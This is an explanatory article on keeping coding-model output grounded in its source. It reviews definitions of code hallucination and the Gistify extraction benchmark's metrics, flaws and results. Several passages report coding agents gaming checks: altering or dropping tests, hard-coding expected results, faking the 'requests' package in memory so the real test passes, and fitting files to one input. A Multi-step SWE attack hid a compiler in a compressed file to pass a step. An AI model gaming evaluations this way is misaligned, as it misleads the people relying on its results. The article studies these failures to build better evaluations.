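# Grounded code generation: keeping a coding model's output tied to its source, and checking that it is

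## Grounded, hallucinated and merely wrong code

Grounded code generation means keeping the code a language model writes tied to a specified source, and checking that it is. The source is usually the files of one software project, but it can also be the real interface of a library or a public catalogue of packages. Grounding is needed when a programmer wants existing code returned, for example moved to another file or extracted from a large program so that it runs alone. The model may instead return code that reads well and runs but appears nowhere in the project.

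A repository, or codebase, holds a project's files, their history and tests. Files use code from elsewhere by importing it. In Python, for example, the line `import json` gives a file access to functions for reading and writing JSON data. A library is a set of such ready-made code, and its API is the set of functions and arguments it offers to other programs. Programmers publish libraries as packages in a package registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust), and an installer fetches whatever the registry holds under the name it is given. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the project's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones.

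A coding agent is a language model that can search, read and edit files, and often run commands, over many steps. *Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents ranging from a model with only a command-line terminal to models with separate tools for navigating a repository, editing files and running tests. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which an agent revises its code until an evaluator, often a test suite, accepts it. Errors that the evaluator doesn't check for can remain in the accepted code.

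### How a model writes code, and how it copies

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from its context, which includes the instructions, any files in view and everything it has written so far. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages: the model learns patterns from a very large body of text, then trains on examples of instructions with good responses, then on human preferences. No step in generation checks whether a function exists, so the model can write a nonexistent name that is probable because it resembles many real ones.

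A model also generates code afresh when it moves a function by writing it out, with the original in its context as a very strong hint, whereas an editor transfers the characters directly. If each token has a small chance ε of coming out wrong, a copy of T tokens is perfect with probability (1 − ε)^T. For example, an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens gives a clean 2,000-token file about 82 percent of the time and a clean 20,000-token file about 14 percent of the time. Later tokens don't correct an earlier error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this for exact matching, where a single wrong token is final and the model goes on writing from its own faulty text.

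How bad this gets depends heavily on what the model is copying. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open-weight models lists of long decimal numbers and asked for Python code containing every number exactly. They ran two batches of 1,100 attempts at each list length. With 100 numbers, 44 percent of the attempts in one batch and 39 percent in the other were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 attempts was perfect. The success rate fell faster than the formula predicts from a fixed error rate. Haque and colleagues attribute this to the model having no counter to track which items it has already written, though they also suspect that some outputs hit a length limit. Random digits are close to a worst case, since one digit gives no clue to the next, and some of the models were already old when tested.

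Ordinary code is much easier to keep intact. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make ten edits to a document, each followed by its inverse, so a perfect model would end with the original document. Across 52 professional domains, even the best three models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models finishing without loss. The scoring ignores surface changes that don't affect meaning, so these models may not have reproduced the files character for character. Still, drift in a short Python file seems possible but uncommon. Giving the models file and code-execution tools did not solve the problem in the other domains, partly because they still tended to write files out.

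When generated code drifts from its source, the changed word can look very natural. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a model that changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving a chunk of code between files. Because `continue` starts the next round of a loop instead of leaving it, an error-logging statement became an infinite loop and the system crashed.

### Grounded relative to a source

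Whether a line of code is grounded depends on the source it is checked against. A precedent for this idea is the test that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed for ordinary prose in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under their test, a source P supports a sentence s if a typical listener would agree with "According to P, s". The result doesn't depend on whether s is true, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article passes.

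Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that people should specify three things before calling an output a hallucination: the reference that counts as true, the part of it that was available to the model, and the rule for settling conflicts. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true, but it contradicts the passage. For code, the reference might be a repository, the available part might be the files an agent opened, and the rule might be that the library version in the project takes precedence over the latest documentation.

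Suppose a repository contains this function, and a programmer asks a model to move it to another file:

```python
import json

def load_settings(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return json.load(f)
```

The model writes this in the new file:

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path

def load_settings(path):
    return json.loads(Path(path).read_text())
```

The last line is grounded in Python's standard library, which contains everything the line uses, but not in the repository, which has no such line. The two versions behave alike for an ordinary settings file. If the model had written `json.load_file(path)`, the line would have been grounded in neither source, because the json module has no such function.

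Code is grounded when the source supports every element of it. This is a stricter standard than the absence of hallucination as Liu and colleagues define it. They sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only false claims as hallucinations, so code that the repository doesn't mention could count as unknown. The two standards agree if we assume that the source is complete and that anything missing from it doesn't exist for the purposes of the task. Liu and colleagues make that assumption for an agent on a web page, where the only buttons are those in the page's code. An instruction to copy only from a repository has the same effect.

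### Three definitions of code hallucination

*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest of the three definitions. It counts code as hallucinated if it looks plausible but "cannot execute as expected or fails to meet specified requirements". Errors that stop a program, such as using an undefined variable, are a subset of hallucinations under this definition. The paper therefore detects hallucinations by running each program on test cases and recording every crash or wrong output, and it treats patterns that recur across many models as types of hallucination. One type, logic deviation, covers code that runs without an error but gives the wrong result, which describes most bugs in human-written code too. The definition makes hallucination measurable by machine, but it no longer separates making something up from getting something wrong.

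Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, use a narrower definition of hallucination. They start from a textbook definition, a response unfaithful to the facts of the world, and take the facts to be existing libraries, APIs or context that the user supplied. Missing packages, functions and parameters count, as do wrong data types, but syntax errors don't because they resemble bad grammar more than false statements. Their helpful shorthand is that hallucinated code would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. In the experiments, though, they count four kinds of Python error (attribute, import, type and module-not-found). A type error can also come from carelessness, such as adding a number to a piece of text, and none of the four would reveal code that conflicts with the user's context but still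 runs.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) defines hallucination as ungrounded generation, in which the model brings in something unreal or impossible, such as a module that nobody ever published or a promise that a theorem rules out. A code error is a defect in a program that is otherwise grounded. The test is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is based on. A quicksort (a standard sorting method) with a wrong boundary is an error, because the algorithm is real and correcting one condition fixes it. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because the module doesn't exist and debugging can't create it. Dasu and colleagues also sort hallucinations by the earliest stage that would catch them. A syntactic hallucination doesn't parse. A semantic one parses but installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.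 A factual one may run without problems but has a false claim in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation.

The debugger test is the best of these tools for separating fabrication from ordinary bugs, but it is less reliable when the wrong code is very close to correct code. If a model writes `json.laod`, it may have invented a function or mistyped a real one, and the debugger's repair is the same small substitution either way. To tell the two apart, one has to decide beforehand what the code was based on, which the test doesn't establish.

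Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination in code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) lists five taxonomies, which classify hallucinations by what the code conflicts with, how it fails when run, or the kind of defect. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, keeps the broad sense and even includes code that does not parse. Gao and colleagues define hallucination by its reliance on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements", but they also count a bubble sort written in place of a merge sort, even though every element of a bubble sort is real. They list how to distinguish hallucinations from mistakes among the field's open problems.

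### Four cases

The differences show up when one takes the definitions to particular pieces of code.

| Case | Tian and colleagues | Miranda-Pena and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop that stops one item early | Hallucination | Error | Error |
| A call to a nonexistent method | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| A real function used for the wrong purpose | Hallucination if the result is wrong | Error if the data types fit | Depends on what the model claims |
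| A correct helper, in a copy-only task | Passes the tests | Conflicts with no library | Hallucination only if the model presents it as copied |

An example of the third case is a model using Python's `strip` to remove "https://" from the front of a web address. The function is real, but it removes any of the listed characters from both ends, so "https://shop.test" becomes "op.te". Dasu and colleagues discuss this kind of misuse as a boundary case. They call it an error when the chosen function could meet the requirement under some reading, and a hallucination when the model describes behaviour that the function lacks. Adding the comment "strip removes the prefix" would make this example a hallucination. It is a little odd for a comment to change the category of the same broken line, but the comment is a separate false statement that a reader may well rely on.

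In the fourth case, a programmer tells the model to assemble a file using only the repository's code, and the model adds its own small helper function, which works. Read literally, Tian and colleagues' definition covers the helper, because the model broke the "copy only" requirement, but their method would miss it because the outputs are right. Miranda-Pena and colleagues' phrase about user-supplied context could cover it too, but a working helper raises none of their four errors. A perfect debugger would have nothing to repair. The helper is a fault only because the repository was the stated source, so an evaluator has to compare the code with the repository to find it.

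That suggests two stricter definitions. Code is hallucinated if it refers to something the source does not contain, or presents such a thing as real. A code error is a bug in code whose functions, libraries and claims are all real. The helper is hallucinated if the source is the repository, because its place in an extracted file presents it as part of the original, but it is fine if the source is Python's standard library.

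### Four separate questions

Much confusion comes from letting one check stand in for another. There are four things one might want to know about a piece of generated code:

- Does it exist in the source?
- Did the model obtain it from the source?
- Does it behave as the source does?
- Are the claims that come with it true, including those in comments, names and explanations?

The answers vary independently. The rewritten `load_settings` fails on existence but passes on behaviour for ordinary files. Whether the model obtained it from the source is debatable, since it may have read the original and paraphrased it. If the model adds that it moved the function unchanged, that claim is false. The line `import json` exists in the repository but also in countless others, so finding it there is little evidence of where the model got it. A model could also reproduce a well-known open-source function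 from its training without opening the file. The second question is whether the output was derived from the source, and a match alone does not establish that.

Code can also behave differently from its source even when every line exists there. For example, swapping two lines of a copied function may change what it does. An exact copy can also reproduce a comment that was already false in the original, so the copy is grounded but the comment's claim is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues' test likewise separates whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is true.

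### When new code is allowed

New code is not suspect in itself, since someone who asks for a feature wants code that does not exist yet. Its source is the request, along with the functions it calls and the packages it imports. A model can also invent requirements. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a data store that discards entries older than thirty days when nobody asked for that. They call this hallucination even if every function is real and every test passes, because they judge by whether the model made something up, regardless of the evaluator's verdict.

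Extraction and moving are different because the repository already holds the answer. The same is true of the data-transfer jobs Haque and colleagues consider, such as copying cryptographic constants or allowlists (lists of what a system permits), where one missing entry changes the policy but the program still runs. Gistify, an extraction benchmark by Lee and colleagues, explicitly requires all content to come from the original codebase, because otherwise a model could pass with arbitrary code that happens to satisfy the command. The agents they tested often altered the test function despite instructions to copy it. Migration is an intermediate case, because moving a project to a new library version forces some lines to change. The instruction has to specify which changes are unavoidable, and everything else should match the original.

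In practice, the two kinds of task blur in refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that agents repeatedly asked to refactor mostly made ordinary edits, added more code than they removed, and sometimes reversed their own earlier changes. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6 percent of agents' refactorings were in commits (recorded sets of changes) whose messages did not mention refactoring, which indicates that agents often mix restructuring with new features or bug fixes. In such a commit, some of the new lines are legitimate and others are not, and no label shows the reviewer which are which. The study recommends that developers make agents commit cleanup separately, which would at least let a reviewer apply one rule to each commit.

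## Checking line by line that code exists in the source

Gistify, the extraction benchmark, applies the copy-only rule line by line. Lee and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They modelled it on how programmers learn an unfamiliar project by picking one command and following the code it runs from file to file. An agent has to do the same and then return the code it followed as a single file.

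### What the agent must produce

The agent starts with a repository and an entry point, which is the command whose behaviour the new file must reproduce. The repository comes in a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, so every agent works in an identical environment. The entry point could be any command, but the experiments use tests from each repository's own suite because these already have a clear expected result.

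Lee and colleagues illustrate the task with a simplified version of `requests`, a Python library for fetching web pages. A test creates an `HTTPAdapter` object. That object's class is in another file and calls a helper, `_basic_auth`, from a third. The extracted file contains the test, the adapter class with its parent class, and the helper. The original test has `s.mount(HTTPAdapter(0, 0))`, but the extracted one has `s.mount("http://", HTTPAdapter(0, 0))`. This is presumably a slip in the diagram, and a good example of a change that readers skim past.

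The file must meet four requirements. It must be self-contained, so it runs without the repository. It must have execution fidelity, meaning it gives the same results as the repository under the entry point. It must be minimal, with no unused functions or lines. And it must satisfy grounded preservation, Lee and colleagues' name for the copy-only rule.

The prompt turns these requirements into detailed rules. The agent must copy every function, class and top-level statement that the entry point executes, and delete whatever the entry point doesn't use, including unused imports and branches. It may not import anything from the repository, though it should leave imports of outside libraries alone. It may not write lines that don't exist in the original files, but it may make small repairs where the file would otherwise be invalid, such as changing indentation or removing an empty `else`. The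 prompt also forbids hard-coding the expected output, simplifying the test, and replacing an outside library with a stub (a stand-in that gives fixed answers). In the default setting the agent may not run any code, so it has to work out which lines the test will reach by reading the code.

After the agent finishes, the evaluator also replaces the test function in the generated file with the original before running the file. Otherwise, an agent could make a broken file pass by weakening the test, for example by deleting the comparison at its end. If the agent left out the test function, the attempt counts as a failure.

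### Scores for behaviour and minimality

Write C for the original repository, G for the generated file and c for the entry point. Execution fidelity is all or nothing:

fidelity = 1 if G runs under c without crashing and out(c, G) = out(c, C); otherwise 0

Here "out" covers which tests pass or fail and the text the program prints, including error messages. Some tests don't suit this comparison, so Lee and colleagues removed those that depend on where a file sits on disk. They also note that programs whose output varies from run to run would need special care. Many tests apply the same code to a list of inputs. The evaluation runs every input, because models that receive only one tend to write a file for that input alone.

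The line execution rate measures minimality:

execution rate = (executable lines of G that run under c) ÷ (all executable lines of G)

Only files that run get an execution rate. The rate excludes comments and blank lines. It also excludes definitions and control-flow lines such as `else:`, because a record of the run doesn't reliably show whether they executed. To test the effect of this exclusion, Lee and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the excluded lines. Those lines make up about 4 percent of a generated file, and including them lowered no model's rate by more than 1.3 points.

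A high execution rate doesn't quite prove that a file is minimal. Python runs the imports at the top of a file when it loads the file, so an unused import still counts as an executed line. A faithful copy can also have a low rate. In one successful extraction from pylint, which checks Python code for likely mistakes, every line matched the source but only 65.5 percent of the executable lines ran. The model had copied a whole function, including a fallback loop that the test never reaches.

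### How a line counts as existing

The line existence rate is the score for grounding:

existence rate = (sum over blocks b of the lines in b that also occur in L_C(b)) ÷ (sum over blocks b of all lines in b)

A block is a class or a function in G, and L_C(b) is the set of lines in the corresponding block of the original repository. If the repository has no corresponding block, L_C(b) is empty and none of the lines count. The algorithm works as follows:

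1. Label each line of G as a comment, a blank, an import, a definition, control flow or an ordinary executable line. Ignore comments and blanks from here on.
2. Parse G and the repository into blocks, with each method inside its class. Treat lines outside any block as a separate top-level group.
3. For each block of G, find the block of the repository with the same name and the same place in the hierarchy. If there is none, mark every line of the block as absent.
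4. Normalise the lines of the remaining blocks: standardise spacing and indentation, strip trailing comments, remove module prefixes and split statements that share a line.
5. Compare each line with the lines of the matching block, using a rule that depends on its type.

For an `if` or `elif`, the algorithm compares the condition with the conditions in the original block. For a definition, it checks each argument separately, along with any decorators (lines starting with `@` that modify the function below them). It splits an import of several names into individual imports. An ordinary line must match in full.

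These allowances exist because moving code into one file forces some edits. A call to `auth._basic_auth(name)` has to become `_basic_auth(name)` once the helper is in the same file, so the evaluator removes the module prefix to make the two match. An agent that follows the prompt will also cut `from typing import Any, Optional` down to the name it needs, and without the special rule for imports, the evaluator would penalize that edit.

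How strict the comparison should be depends on what the copy is for. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the material a coding agent reads. The code lines it keeps must be exact, because the agent later edits a file by quoting the text to replace, and the edit works only if the quotation matches the file. A spacing difference that Gistify ignores could therefore make an edit fail.

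Because the check ignores comments, a model could copy a function perfectly, add a comment that misdescribes it, and still have an existence rate of 100 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose the repository contains this five-line function, which subtracts a discount from a price and then adds 20 percent tax:

```python
def total_price(price, discount):
    assert price >= discount
    price = price - discount
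    price = price * 1.2
    return price
```

The `assert` line stops the program if the discount is larger than the price. The entry point is a test that calls the function with a price of 100 and a discount of 10 and expects 108. Here is how an exact copy and four faulty ones would score:

| Version in the generated file | Matching lines | Existence rate | Result for 100 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
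| Exact copy | 5 of 5 | 100% | 108 |
| Copy without the `assert` line | 4 of 4 | 100% | 108 |
| Definition followed by `return 108` | 1 of 2 | 50% | 108 |
| Exact copy named `price_with_tax` | 0 of 5 | 0% | 108, under the new name |
| Copy with the discount and tax lines swapped | 5 of 5 | 100% | 110 |

The copy without its input check gets full marks because the rate divides by the number of lines in the generated file, so missing lines aren't counted. Gistify needs this property because the agent is supposed to leave out nearly all of the repository. But the `assert` line runs in the test, so the prompt requires the agent to keep it. Omitting it doesn't affect fidelity either, because the test never supplies a discount that is too large.

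The hard-coded version gets 50 percent because its definition line appears in the source. If the file also had 100 correctly copied lines, 101 of its 102 lines would match, a rate of 99 percent, even though the function no longer computes anything. Someone checking a file for invented code should therefore look at the unmatched lines as well as the percentage.

The renamed function has the opposite problem. Its body is identical to the source, but the algorithm finds no block called `price_with_tax`, so it counts all five lines as absent. This is defensible in Gistify, since a test that calls `total_price` won't find the function either. But a score of zero is wrong if you only want to know whether the code was made up.

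Swapping two lines changes the price but not the existence rate, because the algorithm checks only whether each line occurs somewhere in the matching block. Code that repeats the tax line would also score 100 percent, with six of six lines found, and return 129.6. The algorithm can also miss indentation errors. Indentation determines which lines belong to an `if` or a loop in Python, but normalisation removes it, so a line could be moved out of its `if` and still match.

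So the existence rate penalises new lines but not omissions, reordering or repetition. In information retrieval terms, it measures precision (how much of the output is in the source) but not recall (how much of what should have been copied is in the output). Execution fidelity partly makes up for this. It would catch the swapped lines here, because the results differ (110 and 108), but it can't catch a change that doesn't affect the chosen test's result.

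Recall wouldn't be hard to add. A tracing tool can list the source lines that run under the entry point, and an evaluator could count how many of them appear in the generated file. Lee and colleagues do something similar for the test function alone, using a Test F1 score that measures the overlap between the lines of the original test and the generated one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so omitting lines lowers it. For the copy of `total_price` without its `assert`, precision would be 1, recall 4/5 and F1 about 0.89.

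The existence rate is the fraction of lines that can be found in the original repository. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the benchmark, says on its project page that these lines "come from the original repository", but a match doesn't show that the model took them from there.

### Where to look for a match

The evaluator also has to decide how much of the source to search. If a match anywhere in the repository counted, a model could write a new pricing function for an online shop and get credit for its last line, `return price`, which probably already occurs in dozens of places in the shop's code. Gistify compares block by block to avoid such accidental matches.

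A check in a newer benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), shows how large the effect can be. The benchmark gave nine recent models long chains of programming tasks. One chain concerned simdutf, a C++ library that converts text between character encodings at high speed. The researchers removed the library's optimised routines and asked each model to write fast replacements. The original routines are public, so a model could have passed by reproducing them from its training. To check for this, the researchers searched the upstream code (the original project) for the lines that the models had added, leaving out blank lines, braces, comments and preprocessor instructions.

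Over 252 steps, a median of 9 percent of the lines the agents added appeared word for word somewhere in the upstream code, with a maximum of 21 percent. When the evaluation searched only the corresponding upstream file, the median was 0.2 percent and the maximum 5.7 percent. The agents' code was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from where the evaluation looked.

Zeng and colleagues call the 9 percent an upper bound because it includes ordinary C++ lines that match by chance as well as lines that a model reproduced. The bound applies only to verbatim reuse, since the search misses code that a model has reformatted or renamed. They conclude that agents wrote most of the routines themselves, but that the check doesn't rule out memorisation.

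Their purpose was the reverse of Gistify's, because in simdutf a match is a sign of cheating. Chance matches there make original work look copied, but in an extraction task they make invented code look grounded, so the broad search overstates how much of the agent's code is grounded. A search that is too narrow makes grounded code look invented. This happened with the renamed `total_price`, where a search of the whole repository would have found four of its five lines.

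Code also moves often in ordinary projects, so a narrow search can miss it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) tracked how long lines of code lasted. In one group of lines, 56.3 percent were in renamed or moved files, 20.5 percent had moved within their file, and 11.8 percent had been moved or copied from another file. A tracker that searched only the old location would have lost these moved lines.

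It therefore seems best to report two match rates, one for the matching block and one for the whole repository. If a line matches only in the wider repository, a reviewer can check whether it belongs to a renamed function or matches by coincidence. A line that matches in neither is the most likely to be new.

A check can miss copied code that has been renamed or compressed. For their PHP and Ruby tasks, Zeng and colleagues compare the structure of the code's tokens with that of the upstream code, which can reveal copies with new names. They also attacked their own checks during development. In a task to write a compiler for the Protocol Buffers data format, one attack hid the official compiler in a compressed file, unpacked it during the build and ran it, and the step passed. The evaluation now also searches for upstream code inside compressed files.

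### Do people agree with the scores?

To test the existence and execution rates against human judgment, Lee and colleagues recruited three software and AI engineers. Each engineer looked at 15 pairs of generated files, with the two files in a pair coming from different models or agents, and judged which file was more faithful and which was more minimal. The engineers had the definitions of both terms and a record of which code each test executed.

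The study then compared their choices with the rankings that the metrics gave, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For faithfulness and the existence rate, the three engineers' values were 0.81, 0.71 and 0.77, averaging 0.76. For minimality and the execution rate, they were 0.52, 0.72 and 0.58, averaging 0.61. If chance agreement between two options is about one half, a kappa of 0.76 corresponds to agreement on roughly 13 of the 15 pairs.

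This is decent evidence that the existence rate can distinguish more faithful files from less faithful ones. The study is small, though, and some pairs may have been easy to judge. Two of the paper's example files, made by different models for the same pylint test, have existence rates of 100 and 28 percent. In the 28 percent file, the model kept a function's real name but wrote a new body, with a description that began "Minimal version", so the difference is obvious without a metric. The study also compared whole files, so it doesn't show that the algorithm classifies individual lines correctly.

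The engineers' definition of faithfulness was also slightly stricter than the algorithm's. Both penalise moving a method out of its class, which the algorithm catches because the method no longer has a match in the same place. But the engineers' instructions also penalised dropping a parent class, so that `class ABC(DE):` becomes `class ABC:`. The published procedure appears to let this pass, because it checks the arguments that a definition has, and here there are none left.

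### How well the agents did

Lee and colleagues tested four models from 2025, each in three agents: mini-SWE-agent, which has only a terminal, and SWE-agent and GitHub Copilot, which are better equipped. The test set had 25 tests from each of six Python repositories: flask, requests, pylint, scikit-learn, seaborn and debug-gym. The main text mentions five repositories, but the appendix lists six, and the top score of 61.3 percent matches 92 out of 150 tests but no whole number out of 125. Each run was limited to 50 steps, and the evaluation used whatever was in the file when the run ended.

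The table's two fidelity columns show results with and without permission to run code, and the rows are sorted by the first fidelity column. The other columns average over both settings. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Agent | Fidelity, running allowed | Fidelity, no running | Line existence | Line execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Copilot | 61.3 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 80.3 |
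| GPT-5 | Copilot | 60.7 | 58.7 | 66.9 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | 57.3 | 56.7 | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Copilot | 56.0 | 43.3 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Copilot | 55.3 | 58.0 | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 55.3 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 | mini-SWE-agent | 54.0 | 51.0 | 56.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 46.0 | 40.7 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
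| GPT-5 | SWE-agent | 46.0 | 30.7 | 48.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | SWE-agent | 45.3 | 30.9 | 47.9 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | 43.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | mini-SWE-agent | 24.0 | 17.1 | 44.9 | 61.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 in Copilot has the best fidelity, 61.3 percent, and the best existence rate, 69.6 percent. Even with this combination, an average of about three lines in ten had no match in the right place. The model may not have invented all of them, since lines copied exactly still count as absent if their function was renamed or their method was moved out of its class. The average could also cover very different files, some perfect and others mostly rewritten.

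Small differences in fidelity mean little. Each combination ran once, and with 150 tests the sampling error on a score near 60 percent is about 8 points either way, enough to cover the whole gap between the top few rows. Lee and colleagues repeated one combination, GPT-5-mini in SWE-agent, on about 2,500 tests. Fidelity was 46.4 percent on the larger sample and 45.3 on the smaller one, and existence was 47.8 and 47.9 percent, so the smaller sample at least wasn't badly unrepresentative.

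Claude Sonnet 4 tended to preserve more of the original code, and GPT-5 wrote leaner files. In the first preprint, from October 2025, Lee and colleagues mistakenly wrote that GPT models generally have higher existence and Claude models higher execution, which contradicts their own table. The ICLR version omits the sentence.

But the contrast depends a lot on the agent. GPT-5's existence rate was 18 points below Claude Sonnet 4's in SWE-agent but less than 3 points below it in Copilot, where GPT-5 also beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tools and instructions around the model seem to matter about as much as the model itself, since a fixed tendency of one company's models to rewrite code would not produce this pattern.

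Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have had a high existence rate because it opened files more often. The evidence is thin. Their usage figures work out at about 14 file views per test for Claude Sonnet 4, 13 for GPT-5 and 12 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet preserved more code than GPT-5 in two of the three agents.

Only files that run get an execution rate, so each average covers a different set of tests. GPT-5-mini in mini-SWE-agent reproduced the original behaviour in less than a quarter of cases, so its 61.2 percent execution rate probably comes from a small and fairly easy set.

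On 50 pylint tests with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, fidelity fell as the tests involved more function calls and more files. Lee and colleagues then collected 57 of the hardest tests by these two measures. Fidelity on them was 21 percent, compared with 43 percent on an ordinary mix of tests from the same repositories.

These results all come from models that newer ones have long since replaced, and no Gistify results appear to have been published for any 2026 model. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. The kinds of failure are probably more informative, because several come from tendencies that a more capable model might still have.

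### How the attempts failed

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures in SWE-agent into four groups:

| Model | Imports the original repository | No file created | Test function missing | Error or wrong output when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 11 | 72 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 8 | 60 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 10 | 1 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

The counts add up to fewer failures than the fidelity scores imply, so the proportions are safer to rely on than the totals.

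For both GPT models, more than three quarters of the failures were missing tests. Often the model had moved the test function's lines under `if __name__ == "__main__":`, a common Python idiom for code that should run only when someone runs the file directly. pytest then found no test functions. Lee and colleagues suspect the models did this because they had seen the pattern very often. Other files faked the original package in memory instead of copying its code.

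Most of the files that lacked a test still failed when Lee and colleagues added it back, so a missing test doesn't seem to be just a formatting problem that hides otherwise good work. More generally, they found a correlation of 0.76 between the Test F1 score and execution fidelity. Their explanation is that models reason backwards from the test, so a mistake there spoils everything that follows. Part of the correlation may be automatic, though, because a file without the test function gets zero on both measures.

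Claude Sonnet 4 had the best fidelity overall but the most import errors, in which the file imports the package it was supposed to replace. The prompt explicitly forbids this. Such a file would still work on a machine where the repository was installed, so someone who tried it there could easily conclude that the extraction had succeeded.

Most of the Claude models' other failures appeared only when the file ran. In one, the model shortened `class ConfigAttribute(t.Generic[T]):` to `class ConfigAttribute:`. Every line inside the class existed in the source, but the program stopped with an error because other code relied on a feature from the missing parent class. The engineers in the user study had instructions to penalise this same omission, but under the published procedure the shortened first line would probably still count as existing in the source.

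## What matching behaviour and matching text show about origin

Execution fidelity and the line existence rate both compare a finished file with its source. Neither measures how the agent arrived at the file, but people readily draw conclusions about that from such comparisons. The argument from behaviour runs:

1. The generated code gives the same results as the source.
2. Code from anywhere else would be unlikely to give those results.
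3. Therefore the code came from the source.

The argument from text has two versions. If the text matches:

1. The generated text matches the source.
2. A model that hadn't used the source would be unlikely to write the same text.
3. Therefore the model derived its code from the source.

And if it doesn't match:

1. The generated text doesn't match the source.
2. Code derived from the source would still resemble it.
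3. Therefore the code is independent.

A program can check the opening premise of each argument. The middle premise concerns what would happen under other explanations, and comparing two files can't settle that. A likelihood ratio expresses how much the evidence is worth:

LR = P(evidence if derived) ÷ P(evidence if not derived)

A matching `import json` has a ratio near 1, so it provides almost no evidence of origin. A match on a long function with an odd error message has a very high ratio, unless the model could have got the function from somewhere else, such as its training.

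### Would the output have changed?

Derivation is a matter of cause and effect, so the natural test is to change the source and see whether the output changes. In the worked example, the function `total_price` subtracts a discount and adds 20 percent tax. To test whether the agent derived it from the repository, an evaluator could give the agent the same task in a second copy that uses the name `amount` instead of `price`. If the agent copies from the files, `amount` will appear in its output. If it writes the function from memory or makes one up, nothing would lead it to use the new name.

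A new variable name has no effect on the result, so it can reach the output only through the source's text. If the evaluator raised the tax to 25 percent instead, the expected result would go from 108 to 112.5, and an agent that hard-codes the expected result would write the new number. Its output would then depend on what the source does without containing any of the source's code.

A model's output also varies from run to run, so a difference in output means little by itself. The evaluator should look for the planted name and repeat the task a few times on both copies. The test applies to a process for producing code, so someone must be able to run that process again. If a file arrives without its model, instructions and repository, the evaluator can rely only on matches and any existing records.

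### Invented code that passes

Gistify's outputs include clear counterexamples to the argument from behaviour. One task used a test of `CaseInsensitiveDict`, a lookup table in the `requests` library that ignores case. The model had to copy the class and the test into one file. Instead, as Lee and colleagues show, it created a package named `requests` in memory and attached two modules containing only the names that the test suite imports. It then added the package to Python's table of loaded modules, so that any later `import requests` would find the fake. The last lines of the file ran the original test from the repository's test folder.

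Someone who ran that file inside the repository could see the real test pass against a made-up package whose classes may well be genuine copies. Gistify rejects such a file because it lacks the test function, which has little to do with the package being fake.

Other files fit a single input. One `requests` test checks the parsing of content-type headers on a list of examples, including `application/xml` and `text/plain`. When the command named one example, a model wrote a test for `application/json ; charset=utf-8` and left out the rest. The pylint file with an existence rate of 28 percent has the same problem in the function itself. The real function searches upwards through folders to find where a package begins, but the model's version just returns the folder it receives. A comment in the file explains that this is how the specific test uses it. (The file failed anyway, because it lacked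 an import.)

To a large extent, these files pass because the test is weak, and more inputs would expose them. If a fitted file gives wrong results on a fraction p of possible inputs, then n randomly chosen inputs all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, 100 inputs miss it 37 percent of the time, and 500 inputs miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Hidden inputs are best, since the agent can't fit its file to them.

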